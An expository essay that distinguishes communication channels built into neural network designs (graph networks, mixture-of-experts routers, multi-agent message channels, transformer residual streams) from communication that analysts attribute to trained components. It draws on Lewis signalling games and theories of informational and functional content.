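# Communication built into neural networks and communication attributed to them by analysts

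## Four kinds of network and what passes between their parts

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical operations, arranged so that the results of some become the inputs of others. People who build and study these networks often say that the parts communicate, meaning that one part sends a message and another receives it. Sometimes an engineer built a path for these messages before training, and sometimes a researcher analyzed a trained network and concluded that one component was passing information to another. Four designs show the range: graph networks, mixture-of-experts layers, groups of learning agents, and the dense transformer, a standard design for language models.

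All four kinds of network work on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers such as (0.2, −1.3, 4). A layer takes one vector in and gives another out. Typically it multiplies the input by a table of numbers (a matrix), adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in the matrix are the layer's weights, which usually start out random and are adjusted by training. A loss function scores the network's output on each example, with lower scores for better outputs. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions the network does its task more or less well, and nobody has chosen the value of any particular weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding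 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Graph networks

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. A molecule can be treated as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) brought at least eight earlier designs under one scheme, the message passing neural network. They used it to predict properties of small organic molecules, such as how tightly the atoms hold together. The network takes a description of each atom and bond and outputs a predicted number.

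In between, every node $v$ has a state $h_v$, a vector that changes from one time step to the next. One step takes two formulas, in which the prime marks the new state:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})$$

$$h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{vw}$ describes the edge between $v$ and $w$. The message function $M$ computes one vector for each neighbour, and the update function $U$ combines the sum of these vectors with the node's old state to give its new state. After a fixed number of steps, a readout function computes the prediction from all the node states. The prediction must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. Training changes the message, update and readout functions but not the graph, which is part of the data.

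The message function varies in complexity. In the gated graph neural network, one of the designs that Gilmer and colleagues collected, the message is the neighbour's state multiplied by a learned matrix, with a separate matrix for each type of edge. In the interaction network, a small neural network computes the message from both nodes' states and the edge. *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates* (2018) adds a rule for updating the edge descriptions and explains its formulas in terms of "sending and receiving vertices", so the vocabulary of communication comes from within the field.

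A small case in numbers helps. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, work with a simple version in which each node's new state is

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big)$$

The message is just the neighbour's current state. $W_1$ weights the node's own state, $W_2$ weights the sum of the neighbours' states, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. For example, suppose three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have the single numbers 1, 2 and 4 as their states, with $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and ReLU for $\sigma$. ReLU changes nothing here because every number is positive.

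| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum arriving in step 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| State after step 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Sum arriving in step 2 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| State after step 2 | 4.25 | 8 | 7.25 |

If the readout adds up the final states, the output is 19.5. If C starts at 6 instead of 4, A is still 2 after one step, because A and C share no edge. After two steps A is 4.75 rather than 4.25, because C's value has reached it through B. B receives only the sum of its neighbours' values, so its update in step 1 would be the same if they had held 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 4. If training set $W_2$ to zero, the sums would still arrive at every node but have no effect, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe as the natural way for such a network to ignore its graph.

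### Mixture-of-experts layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which successive layers alter. In a dense model, every token goes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several parallel networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer.

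A small function, the router, makes the selection. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard formulas. The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score, or logit, per expert: $s = W_r x$. The softmax function turns the $N$ scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_N}}$$

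The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its $p_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a token gets the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four experts. Softmax gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$ the output is $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$, and experts 3 and 4 do not process this token. In Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer's design, $k$ is 1. Other designs, such as *EMO* (2026), also allow for shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router.

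Each selected expert therefore receives the same input, the token's own vector $x$. The experts exchange nothing with one another inside the layer. They are often on different chips, and the "communication costs" that Fedus and colleagues set out to reduce come from moving data between those chips.

The router learns along with the rest of the model. The main loss for a language model of this kind is usually $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token given the ones before it. Picking the top $k$ is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, but $p_i$ also multiplies the expert's output, and the gradient reaches the router that way. Left to this loss alone, routers tend to send most tokens to a handful of experts, and the others get too little training to be of use. Fedus and colleagues therefore add a load-balancing loss:

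$$\alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to expert $i$, and $\alpha$ (0.01 in the paper) sets the weight of load balancing relative to the main task. With four experts, the expression equals $\alpha$ when the tokens are split evenly and $2.8\alpha$ when they all go to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.7.

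*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a newer method that drops this extra loss and gives each expert a bias, which the layer adds to the expert's logit before the top-$k$ choice. After each batch, the bias goes down for overloaded experts and up for underloaded ones. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such biases only to select experts and computes the weights on their outputs from the unbiased scores. It also uses a small balancing loss, so the two methods can be combined. In the example with four logits, a bias of −1.5 on expert 2 would send the token to expert 3 instead, even though the token is the same.

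How a token is processed can also depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Fedus and colleagues cap the number of tokens each expert can process at an even share of the tokens multiplied by a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a factor of 1.25, the cap is 160. Any token over the cap skips the experts and passes to the next layer unchanged.

### Agents with a message channel

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that takes in an observation, picks an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its weights to raise the total reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) puts several such agents into one task. They share a reward, but each privately observes only part of the situation. At every step, each agent selects an environment action, which affects the task, and a message, which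 the other agents can observe. The message can affect the task and the reward only by influencing what the other agents do.

Agent $a$'s network estimates $Q^a(o_t^a, m_{t-1}^{a'}, h_{t-1}^a, u)$, the total future reward to expect from action $u$, given the agent's own observation $o$, the other agent's previous message $m$ and the agent's memory $h$. A second set of outputs scores the possible messages in the same way. The messages have no preset meanings, which makes learning difficult. A sender that tries a useful message gets no reward unless the receiver already responds in the right way, and without a reward, training makes the sender less likely to send that message again.

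Foerster and colleagues tried two arrangements. In RIAL, agents send discrete symbols from a fixed set both during and after training. No gradient passes between agents, so each learns what to send from reward alone. In DIAL, the sender's network passes a real number, with random noise added, directly into the receiver's network during training, so the receiver's errors yield a gradient for the sender's weights. After training, the sender transmits each number as one bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.

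Whether networks exchange continuous vectors or discrete symbols affects what counts as an agent. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that passing a continuous vector between two networks is equivalent to adding a layer inside a single larger network. In their view, the discrete symbol makes such a system truly multi-agent. The standard example of discrete communication is the referential game. A sender network gets two pictures, say of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and emits one symbol from a fixed alphabet. A receiver network gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, without the mark, and points to one. If it points to the target, both networks get a reward. The symbols have no meaning at the start and acquire any use they have through the game.

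Language models can also serve as agents, and they mostly exchange ordinary text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes how the sending model samples a string of tokens and transmits it, and the receiving model turns it back into vectors of its own. People already used these words before the agents did, unlike the symbols of a referential game. *MOC* (2026) treats such a system as a directed graph, with a matrix entry $A_{ij} = 1$ when agent $i$ can send to agent $j$. This is the layout of a graph network, with a whole language model at each node and text on the edges. Some experimental systems pass internal vectors instead of text, often the cached intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), part of what the sender transmits is vectors that correspond to no token.

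### Dense transformers

A dense transformer, which has no separate experts or second agent, takes in text as tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A table of learned vectors, the embedding, supplies a starting vector for each position in the text. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream.

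Each layer has two parts. One is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only part that carries anything from one position to another. For each position a head multiplies the residual stream $h$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $t'$ up to and including $t$ by taking their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add them up), divides by a constant, and applies softmax. The results are attention weights $A_{t,t'}$, which add up to one for each $t$. The head then adds to the stream at position $t$

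$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys settle how much position $t$ takes from each position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it takes and in what form.

The other part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately and adds

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

A neuron consists of one row of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$. The row turns the stream into a single number, the function $\sigma$ transforms that number, and the neuron adds the column, scaled by the result, to the stream. A mixture-of-experts model is a transformer in which an expert layer replaces this MLP in some or all layers, so it also has attention heads and a residual stream.

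Written out in full, as Barez and colleagues do, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big)$$

that is, the embedding plus every output so far. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply before each part.) After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

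The vocabulary of communication comes largely from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, not from these formulas. They say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights and "writes" to it when it adds its output, and they describe attention heads as moving information between tokens. They call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights and treat the product as a "virtual" connection between the two, however many layers lie in between.

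The sum doesn't show which component contributed what. If one head adds 3 along some direction and another adds 4, later components receive only the total, 7. Heads also can't address their output to particular components, since every later component can read whatever they add. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, not counting neurons, and the architecture connects all the pairs in the same way. Researchers looking for the connections that matter usually start from the graph of all possible connections and, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, pick out a circuit, which is a sparse part of the graph responsible for a given behaviour.

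In a graph network, an expert layer or a team of agents, the designer specifies the connections between parts before training begins. In a dense transformer, the designer specifies one very broad connection, from everything earlier to everything later, and analysts propose many of the narrower ones between particular heads. It is an open question what either kind of connection shows, since a designed connection may be given a weight of zero, and an analyst may connect two components whose weights happen to line up even though nothing that affects the output passes between them.

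## What it means for communication to be built in

A built-in channel is a variable that the architecture dedicates to carrying output from one identified part of a system to another, whatever training later does with it. Anyone who has a network's program can therefore find its built-in channels before training starts. In the agents that Foerster and colleagues trained, for example, each agent's network has an input reserved for the other agent's last message. That input exists even when the weights are random and the messages are noise.

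An attributed role is a label such as "sender", "reader" or "mover" that an analyst gives a component after training, based on its weights or behaviour. For attention heads, such labels can't come from the program. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer work independently and the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer would therefore leave the model's computation unchanged. So if head 3 turns out to copy names, nothing in the design assigned that role to head 3 rather than head 7.

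### What a design fixes

A designer can fix a channel's endpoints, medium, timing and format. In Foerster and colleagues' setup, two agents communicate through the reserved input, and a message sent at one time step arrives at the next. In one version, each message is a symbol from a fixed set. These choices limit what training can achieve. With four symbols, one message can distinguish at most four situations, however long the agents train.

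The order of computation within a layer can rule out a connection between two components. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that most current language models run a layer's attention heads before its MLP, so the MLP can use what the heads have just added to the residual stream. In some models, such as PaLM, the MLP uses the stream as it was before the layer began, so training cannot make a head affect the MLP in the same layer.

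Training determines what the sender writes, whether the receiver's behaviour depends on it, and what it stands for, if anything. The formula for attention shows what the designer fixes and what is left to training. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) explains that the designer adds minus infinity to the scores of all later positions before the softmax, because a language model must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. The weights of those later positions are then exactly zero, whatever the model learns. Softmax gives every other position a weight above zero, but training can make that weight 0.9 or one in a billion. Training can also set the head's value matrix to zero, in which case the weights make no difference.

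### What an attributed role claims

When analysts say that two components communicate, they usually mean something of the form "B uses A's output as conveying X". Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and correctly gives "are" a high probability. An analyst might say that a late head, B, uses the output of an early head, A, as conveying that the subject is plural. That combines three claims:

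- A's output depends on whether the subject is plural.
- What B does depends on A's output.
- B responds to the plurality in A's output and not to something else in it.

The last claim can fail while the others hold. Suppose A adds two numbers to the stream. The first is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the second is the number of words since the subject. Here A adds (1, 3). Suppose also that B's weights for these numbers are 0 and 1, so B receives only the 3. An analyst who replaced A's output with (0, 9), from a longer sentence about a single key, would see B's behaviour change and might conclude that B responds to plurality, although it responds only to distance.

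A built-in channel doesn't make any of the three claims true. One agent may send the same symbol at every step, or the other may ignore what it receives. The design does specify which components are A and B and which variable to examine for X. In a dense transformer, the analyst has to find A, B and the variable.

### A transformer as a graph network

Attention moves information between token positions by design, which makes transformers a hard case for this distinction. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, argues that a transformer simply is a graph network. The nodes are the tokens, and every token has an edge to every other. For one attention head, the message from token $j$ to token $i$ is

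$$m_{ij} = w_{ij}\,W_V h_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Token $i$ adds up its messages, and the sum and its old state go through an MLP to give the new state. With several heads, there are several messages per edge. Joshi compares this with the graph attention network, an existing kind of graph network that weights each neighbour by attention. The formulas are almost identical, except that one sum runs over a node's neighbours and the other over all tokens. A graph attention network is therefore a transformer whose attention only covers neighbours.

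The graph is incomplete for language models that generate text, because a token cannot receive information from later tokens. With four tokens, this leaves 10 of the 16 possible connections, counting each token's connection to itself.

Softmax also makes attention a slightly awkward fit for the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, in which a message depends on two nodes and the edge between them. An attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens the receiver attends to. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 2, and so weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first score rises to 2, the weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token's message shrinks by a fifth, although neither that token nor the receiver has changed. Attention still fits the scheme if each token sends two things, its exponentiated score and its value multiplied by that score. The receiver then sums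 each and divides the second sum by the first. So I see no reason here to reject the equivalence.

The nodes of the graph in this equivalence are tokens, and heads and layers are part of the rules by which tokens exchange messages. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the claim that head 3 in layer 2 sends something to head 7 in layer 5. One can therefore accept that transformers have built-in channels between positions and still hold that every role of a particular head is attributed by analysts.

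The graph also carries little information, since all texts of the same length have the same graph, whereas a molecule's bonds distinguish it from other molecules. Only the attention weights differ between such texts, and the model computes those from the text with learned matrices. *Graph Variate Neural Networks* (2025) therefore describes attention as an operation on a directed graph that comes from the data. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) also says that a transformer learns to give token $j$ a high weight exactly when the graph should contain a strong edge from $j$ to $i$. This claim attributes a role to the weight, because a high weight shows only that token $i$ takes a large share of its input from $j$, and the task may not need that input. The two papers also draw the arrows in opposite directions, the first from the token that attends and the second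 from the token whose value moves.

Some models also learn which connections to use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, describes attention layers that compress every four positions into one entry and then select a limited number of entries for each query. For a text of a million tokens, the smaller of its two models selects 512 of about 250,000 entries. The designer decides how many distant connections each position gets, and a learned component picks them.

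### The residual stream as a medium without addresses

In the standard design, heads and MLPs write their output only to the residual stream. Within one pass through the network, the stream is therefore the only path from one layer to a later one. Information that moves between positions also comes from the stream, because a head computes its keys and values from the stream at each position. When the model generates text, each new token also becomes part of the input for the next pass, which is the only way a late layer can affect an early one.

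The residual stream is a built-in channel, but the design doesn't specify which components communicate through it, so the existence of a path between two particular heads is no evidence that they communicate. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The design therefore doesn't assign any particular dimension to a function or component. There are also too few dimensions for each neuron to have its own. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 neurons for every dimension.

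A component can still send information to only some later components by writing in directions that only those components read. Training sets these directions. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes small subspaces of the residual stream that earlier layers write to and later layers read from, and calls them communication channels. Under the definition used here, they are attributed channels, because nothing in the program reserves those subspaces.

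Some recent models do have addresses. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, explain that in the ordinary stream, earlier outputs are "no longer individually addressable". A design called attention residuals, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, introduced, keeps them apart. Each attention or MLP part of a layer gets as its input

$$\tilde{h} = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot \bar{s}_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot \bar{s}_j}}$$

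where $s_0$ is the embedding, each later $s_i$ is the output of one earlier part, $\bar{s}_i$ is a rescaled copy of it, and $q$ is a learned vector. Take the earlier example of two outputs with the values 3 and 4, which the ordinary stream merges into 7. Here a layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 3.1, and one with the weights reversed gets 3.9.

In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, $q$ starts at zero, so at first every part takes an equal share from each source. The design supplies the addresses, and which of them are used is learned in training. These addresses are fairly coarse, since all the heads in a layer share one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with this design whose addresses are coarser still, because the outputs of eight attention and expert modules are added into a single block and later blocks can address only the total.

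DeepSeek-V4 takes a different approach and widens the stream to four parallel vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. Each layer $F$ updates them as follows:

$$X' = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

$A$ combines the four vectors into one input for the layer, $C$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B$ mixes them directly. All three depend partly on the current input. *mHC* (2025), which proposed this version, requires the entries of $B$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one, so that the mixing stays stable over many layers.

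The stream is still the only path here if "the stream" means all four vectors. With attention residuals, this is true only if the stream includes the stored outputs, and later layers are no longer limited to a single total. Analysts may need new methods for such models. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to models with several.

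### What a router fixes

With a router, the designer decides which experts a token could go to, and training usually determines which ones it does go to. In the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, each expert layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. A token goes to six of the 256, which allows about 370 billion combinations. The program shows that the router chooses by comparing scores, but not why a token's vector gets a high score for expert 40. As described earlier, adjustments for load can also change the choice, so it doesn't always depend on the token alone.

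In the first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4, experts are picked by a predefined hash function instead of a learned router. The function is a fixed rule that turns the token's number in the vocabulary into a choice of experts, so the word "bank" gets the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about money. This rule fully explains why a token went to particular experts, and it involves no learning, though training still determines what the experts do with the tokens. The hash also makes the experts in these layers differ by design, so exchanging the weights of two experts would change the model's output. With a learned router, swapping the router's scores for the two experts as well would cancel that change.

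### Whether every connection is a channel

A sceptic could object that the distinction between built-in and attributed communication is empty, because every neural network is a graph of calculations in which the result of one operation goes into the next. If every such connection is a channel, then all communication in neural networks is built in. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counts about 630 million candidate channels between pairs of components in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and 130 billion in the larger Pythia-6.9B. Wang notes that these are channels the weights permit, not those the model actually uses.

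This objection doesn't apply if the definition requires both a dedicated variable and separable parties. A variable is dedicated if changing it could change what B gets from A without changing what anything else gets from A. The connections between neurons in GPT-2 fail this test because the model has no separate variable for what one neuron contributes to another's input.

Built-in communication requires separable parties as well as a dedicated variable. Each party must have some information that the other lacks. A simple two-layer network has a dedicated variable, since the numbers that leave layer 1 go only to layer 2, but most people would call this one calculation in two stages. Two agents with private observations clearly meet the condition, as do two nodes of a graph or two token positions, each with its own state. Experts are a borderline case. They have their own weights, but an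 expert's only information about the current token is the vector it receives, as with layer 2. Dispatching a token resembles sending a message mainly because the token could have gone to a different expert.

Whether two networks are separate can change over time. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that exchanging a continuous vector makes two networks into one. This applies to the DIAL agents during training but not afterwards, when they exchange only single bits.

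I therefore take "built in" to be a matter of degree along several dimensions. The table shows what determines each feature of a channel in the four systems. For the dense transformer, the table covers only the channels between heads and MLPs, because the channels between positions are more like those of a graph network.

| | Graph network | Mixture-of-experts layer | Agents with a message channel | Dense transformer |
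|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible endpoints | The graph in the data | The designer: any token, any routed expert | The designer | The order of the components |
| Recipients of a particular message | The graph: all neighbours | Training, or a hash function | Usually the designer | None singled out; training sets who responds |
| Medium | A message per edge, often summed on arrival | The token's vector | A separate input, or text | One shared sum |
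| Timing | One edge per step | Within the layer | Often the next time step | Any later point in the pass |
| Format | Vector | Vector | Symbol, number, vector or text | Vector |
| What the sender writes | Input data at first, then training | Training | Training | Training |
| Whether it affects the receiver | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| What it stands for, if anything | Input data at first, then training | Training | Training; for text, also human usage | Training |

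## What it takes for a message to carry meaning

In most of these systems, training determines what a message stands for, if it stands for anything. Philosophers who ask what it takes for a message to stand for something often start from a simple game that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969).

### The Lewis signalling game

The usual example, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith also use in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church could see whether the British army was coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere couldn't, but he could prepare the defences. The sexton was to hang one lantern in the tower for land and two for sea.

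In the general game, a sender observes the state of the world but can only send a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal but can act. The sender's rule assigns signals to states, and the receiver's rule assigns acts to signals. Each combination of state and act gives each player a payoff.

The lantern code is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player would gain by changing only his own rule. The opposite code, with two lanterns for land, is also an equilibrium, so nothing about a single lantern makes it suited to mean "land". Another equilibrium involves no communication. If the sexton hangs one lantern every night, Revere can do no better than make the same preparations every night, and if Revere does that, the sexton has no reason to vary the lanterns.

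Lewis assumed that the players were rational, largely agreed about what they wanted and knew a lot about each other. Brian Skyrms showed in the 1990s that signalling can arise without rationality. In his models, the players need not understand their rules, and natural selection or trial-and-error learning makes the rules that work well more common. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can stabilize signalling: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of successful individuals, and rational choice. In all four, the sender and receiver each have their rule partly because of what the other does.

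These processes don't always produce signalling. If one of two states has a probability of 0.9, a receiver that always performs the act suited to that state already gets 90% of the highest possible payoff. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) reports that simulated populations frequently end up with uninformative signals when the states have unequal probabilities.

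### Informational content

A message has informational content if it changes the probability of some state of the world. Shea and colleagues write the content of a message $M$ as the list of probabilities that the states have given $M$:

$$\langle P(S_1 \mid M),\ P(S_2 \mid M),\ \dots \rangle$$

Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Suppose the possible states are an eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator, each with a probability of 0.25. A call that monkeys give only for leopards has the content ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩, and a call they give equally often for leopards and snakes has the content ⟨0, 0.5, 0.5, 0⟩. Skyrms instead divides each new probability by the old one and takes the base-2 logarithm, which for the leopard-only call gives 2 for the leopard and minus infinity for the other states. The simpler list of probabilities needs an extra rule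 that a message has no informational content if it leaves every probability unchanged.

Informational content depends on how likely the states are and on the sender's rule. It doesn't depend on the receiver's rule, so a call carries just as much information even if no monkey ever reacts.

According to Skyrms, a message amounts to a proposition when it rules out some states, and the proposition is that one of the remaining states holds. Birch points out in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no message could then be false. If vervets sometimes give the leopard call for a cheetah, the call doesn't rule out a cheetah, so its content is "leopard or cheetah", which is true in both cases. Birch proposes instead that the content of a signal is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. If vervets would give the call only for leopards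 at that equilibrium, the call is false when a monkey gives it for a cheetah.

### Functional content

Shea and colleagues solve the problem with a second kind of content, functional content, which depends on why the players keep their rules. A message has functional content only if the sender and receiver are at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. The receiver must also respond to the message differently from at least one other available message. Finally, some state of the world, which is the functional content, must hold on some occasions when the sender sends the message, and the match between that state and the receiver's response must help to keep both rules in place.

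To compute it, Shea and colleagues start from a baseline, the average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always performs the single best act. When both players have the same payoffs and the receiver always responds to $M$ with the same act, each state gets the number

$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,\big(v_i - \bar v\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the payoff of that act in state $S_i$ and $\bar v$ is the baseline. States with payoffs at or below the baseline get zero. Dividing each number by their total gives a list that sums to one. (If the players' payoffs differ, both must be above their baselines, and the smaller surplus counts.)

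One game that Shea and colleagues analyse has three equally likely states but only two messages. Both players receive the same payoffs, which are as follows.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Without signals, the best choice is always act 3, which yields an average payoff of 4. At the best equilibrium, the sender sends $M_1$ in states 1 and 2 and $M_2$ in state 3, and the receiver responds to $M_1$ with act 1 and to $M_2$ with act 3. The informational content of $M_1$ is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩. Act 1 yields 7 in state 1, which is above the baseline, but only 4 in state 2, which is not. The functional content of $M_1$ is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "state 1".

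By this definition, $M_1$ is false whenever the sender sends it in state 2. Shea and colleagues overlook this and call a different game their first case of false content. In that game, males signal high quality to females. High-quality males always send the signal, which reduces their payoff only slightly, and low-quality males sometimes send it, at a larger reduction. At the equilibrium in question, half the signals come from low-quality males, and females accept half the males who signal. Although the signal doesn't rule out low quality, its functional content is "high quality", because both sides gain from a mating only if the male is of high quality. A low-quality male who sends it therefore sends something false. If the female accepts him, Shea and colleagues call it deception, because the false message benefits him and harms her.

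Two parts of a network that always have the same payoff can't deceive each other in this sense, since no outcome is good for one and bad for the other. They can still exchange false messages, as in the game with three states, because they have fewer messages than they need.

### One game with four outcomes

A smaller game shows how the two kinds of content come apart. There are two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. Both players get 1 if the number of the act matches the number of the state and 0 otherwise. Consider four ways of playing it:

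- **Correct use.** The sender sends $M_1$ in state 1 and $M_2$ in state 2. The receiver responds to $M_1$ with act 1 and to $M_2$ with act 2.
- **Ignored.** The sender does the same, but the receiver always performs act 1.
- **Worst use.** The sender does the same, but the receiver responds to $M_1$ with act 2 and to $M_2$ with act 1.
- **Random but obeyed.** The sender picks a message by tossing a coin, and the receiver responds as in correct use.

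Mutual information measures how much a message $M$ reveals about the state $S$:

$$I(S;M) = H(S) + H(M) - H(S,M), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

When the sender uses the messages correctly, each of the three entropies $H$ is 1, so the message carries 1 bit about the state. If the messages are random, all four combinations of state and message are equally likely, $H(S,M)$ is 2, and the message carries 0 bits. To measure influence on the receiver, an experimenter can replace the sender's messages with an even random mixture of $M_1$ and $M_2$ and compute the mutual information between message and act.

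| | Information about the state | Influence of an evenly varied message on the act | Mean payoff | Functional content of $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | State 1 |
| Ignored | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 | None |
| Worst use | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | None |
| Random but obeyed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | None |

The first column of numbers corresponds to positive signalling, in which the message depends on what the sender observes, and the second to positive listening, in which the receiver behaves differently when the message changes. Correct use and worst use have the same values in both columns and differ only in payoff, so an analyst who doesn't know what the system is for can't tell them apart.

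The baseline is 0.5, the payoff for always performing the same act. In correct use, $M_1$ leads to act 1, which gives a payoff of 1 in state 1, and neither player could gain by changing its rule. In the ignored version, the receiver treats all messages alike and would raise the payoff to 1 by following them. In worst use, the payoff is not above the baseline in any state, and either player could raise it from 0 to 1 by reversing its rule.

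When the messages are random but the receiver still acts on them, the formula alone gives the wrong answer. $M_1$ occurs in state 1 half the time, where act 1 has a payoff of 1, above the baseline. In state 2, act 1 has a payoff of 0. The formula therefore gives ⟨1, 0⟩, the same as in correct use. Only the equilibrium condition rules this case out, because the sender could raise the payoff to 1 by matching its messages to the states. The receiver couldn't gain by changing its rule, since no rule can make random messages useful.

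These games use separate symbols, whereas most neural networks pass vectors. Planer and Godfrey-Smith discuss an intermediate case, in which animals give louder alarm calls when a predator is closer. Loudness has a role in communication if listeners flee faster from louder calls, but not if they react only to the presence of a call, however well its loudness tracks distance. Likewise, a network's vectors may differ in length or direction from one occasion to the next, but these differences are part of the communication only if the receiving component responds to them.

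### Signals and cues

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. A farmer can infer from dark clouds that rain is likely, but the clouds don't form to inform anyone. Godfrey-Smith explains in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* that feedback from a cue's use doesn't affect the process that produces it. Clouds would stay the same if farmers stopped looking at them. Vervet alarm calls are signals, because if vervets stopped reacting to them, selection would no longer favour calling and the calls might disappear.

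Cues can carry a lot of information, but Godfrey-Smith argues that they rarely become complex in ways that a simple receiver can use. A detective can work out a complicated story from a footprint, but most of that story comes from the detective's reasoning. DNA is an exception because it's complex and the machinery that reads it is simple. Godfrey-Smith thinks it still has no sender, because mutation and selection shaped the sequences without anyone writing them.

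The simple graph network described earlier contains both. In the first step, each node receives its neighbours' input values, which are cues because they come from the data and training can't change them. In the second step, it receives its neighbours' states, which are computed with trained weights. Training may have adjusted those weights because of what other nodes do with the states.

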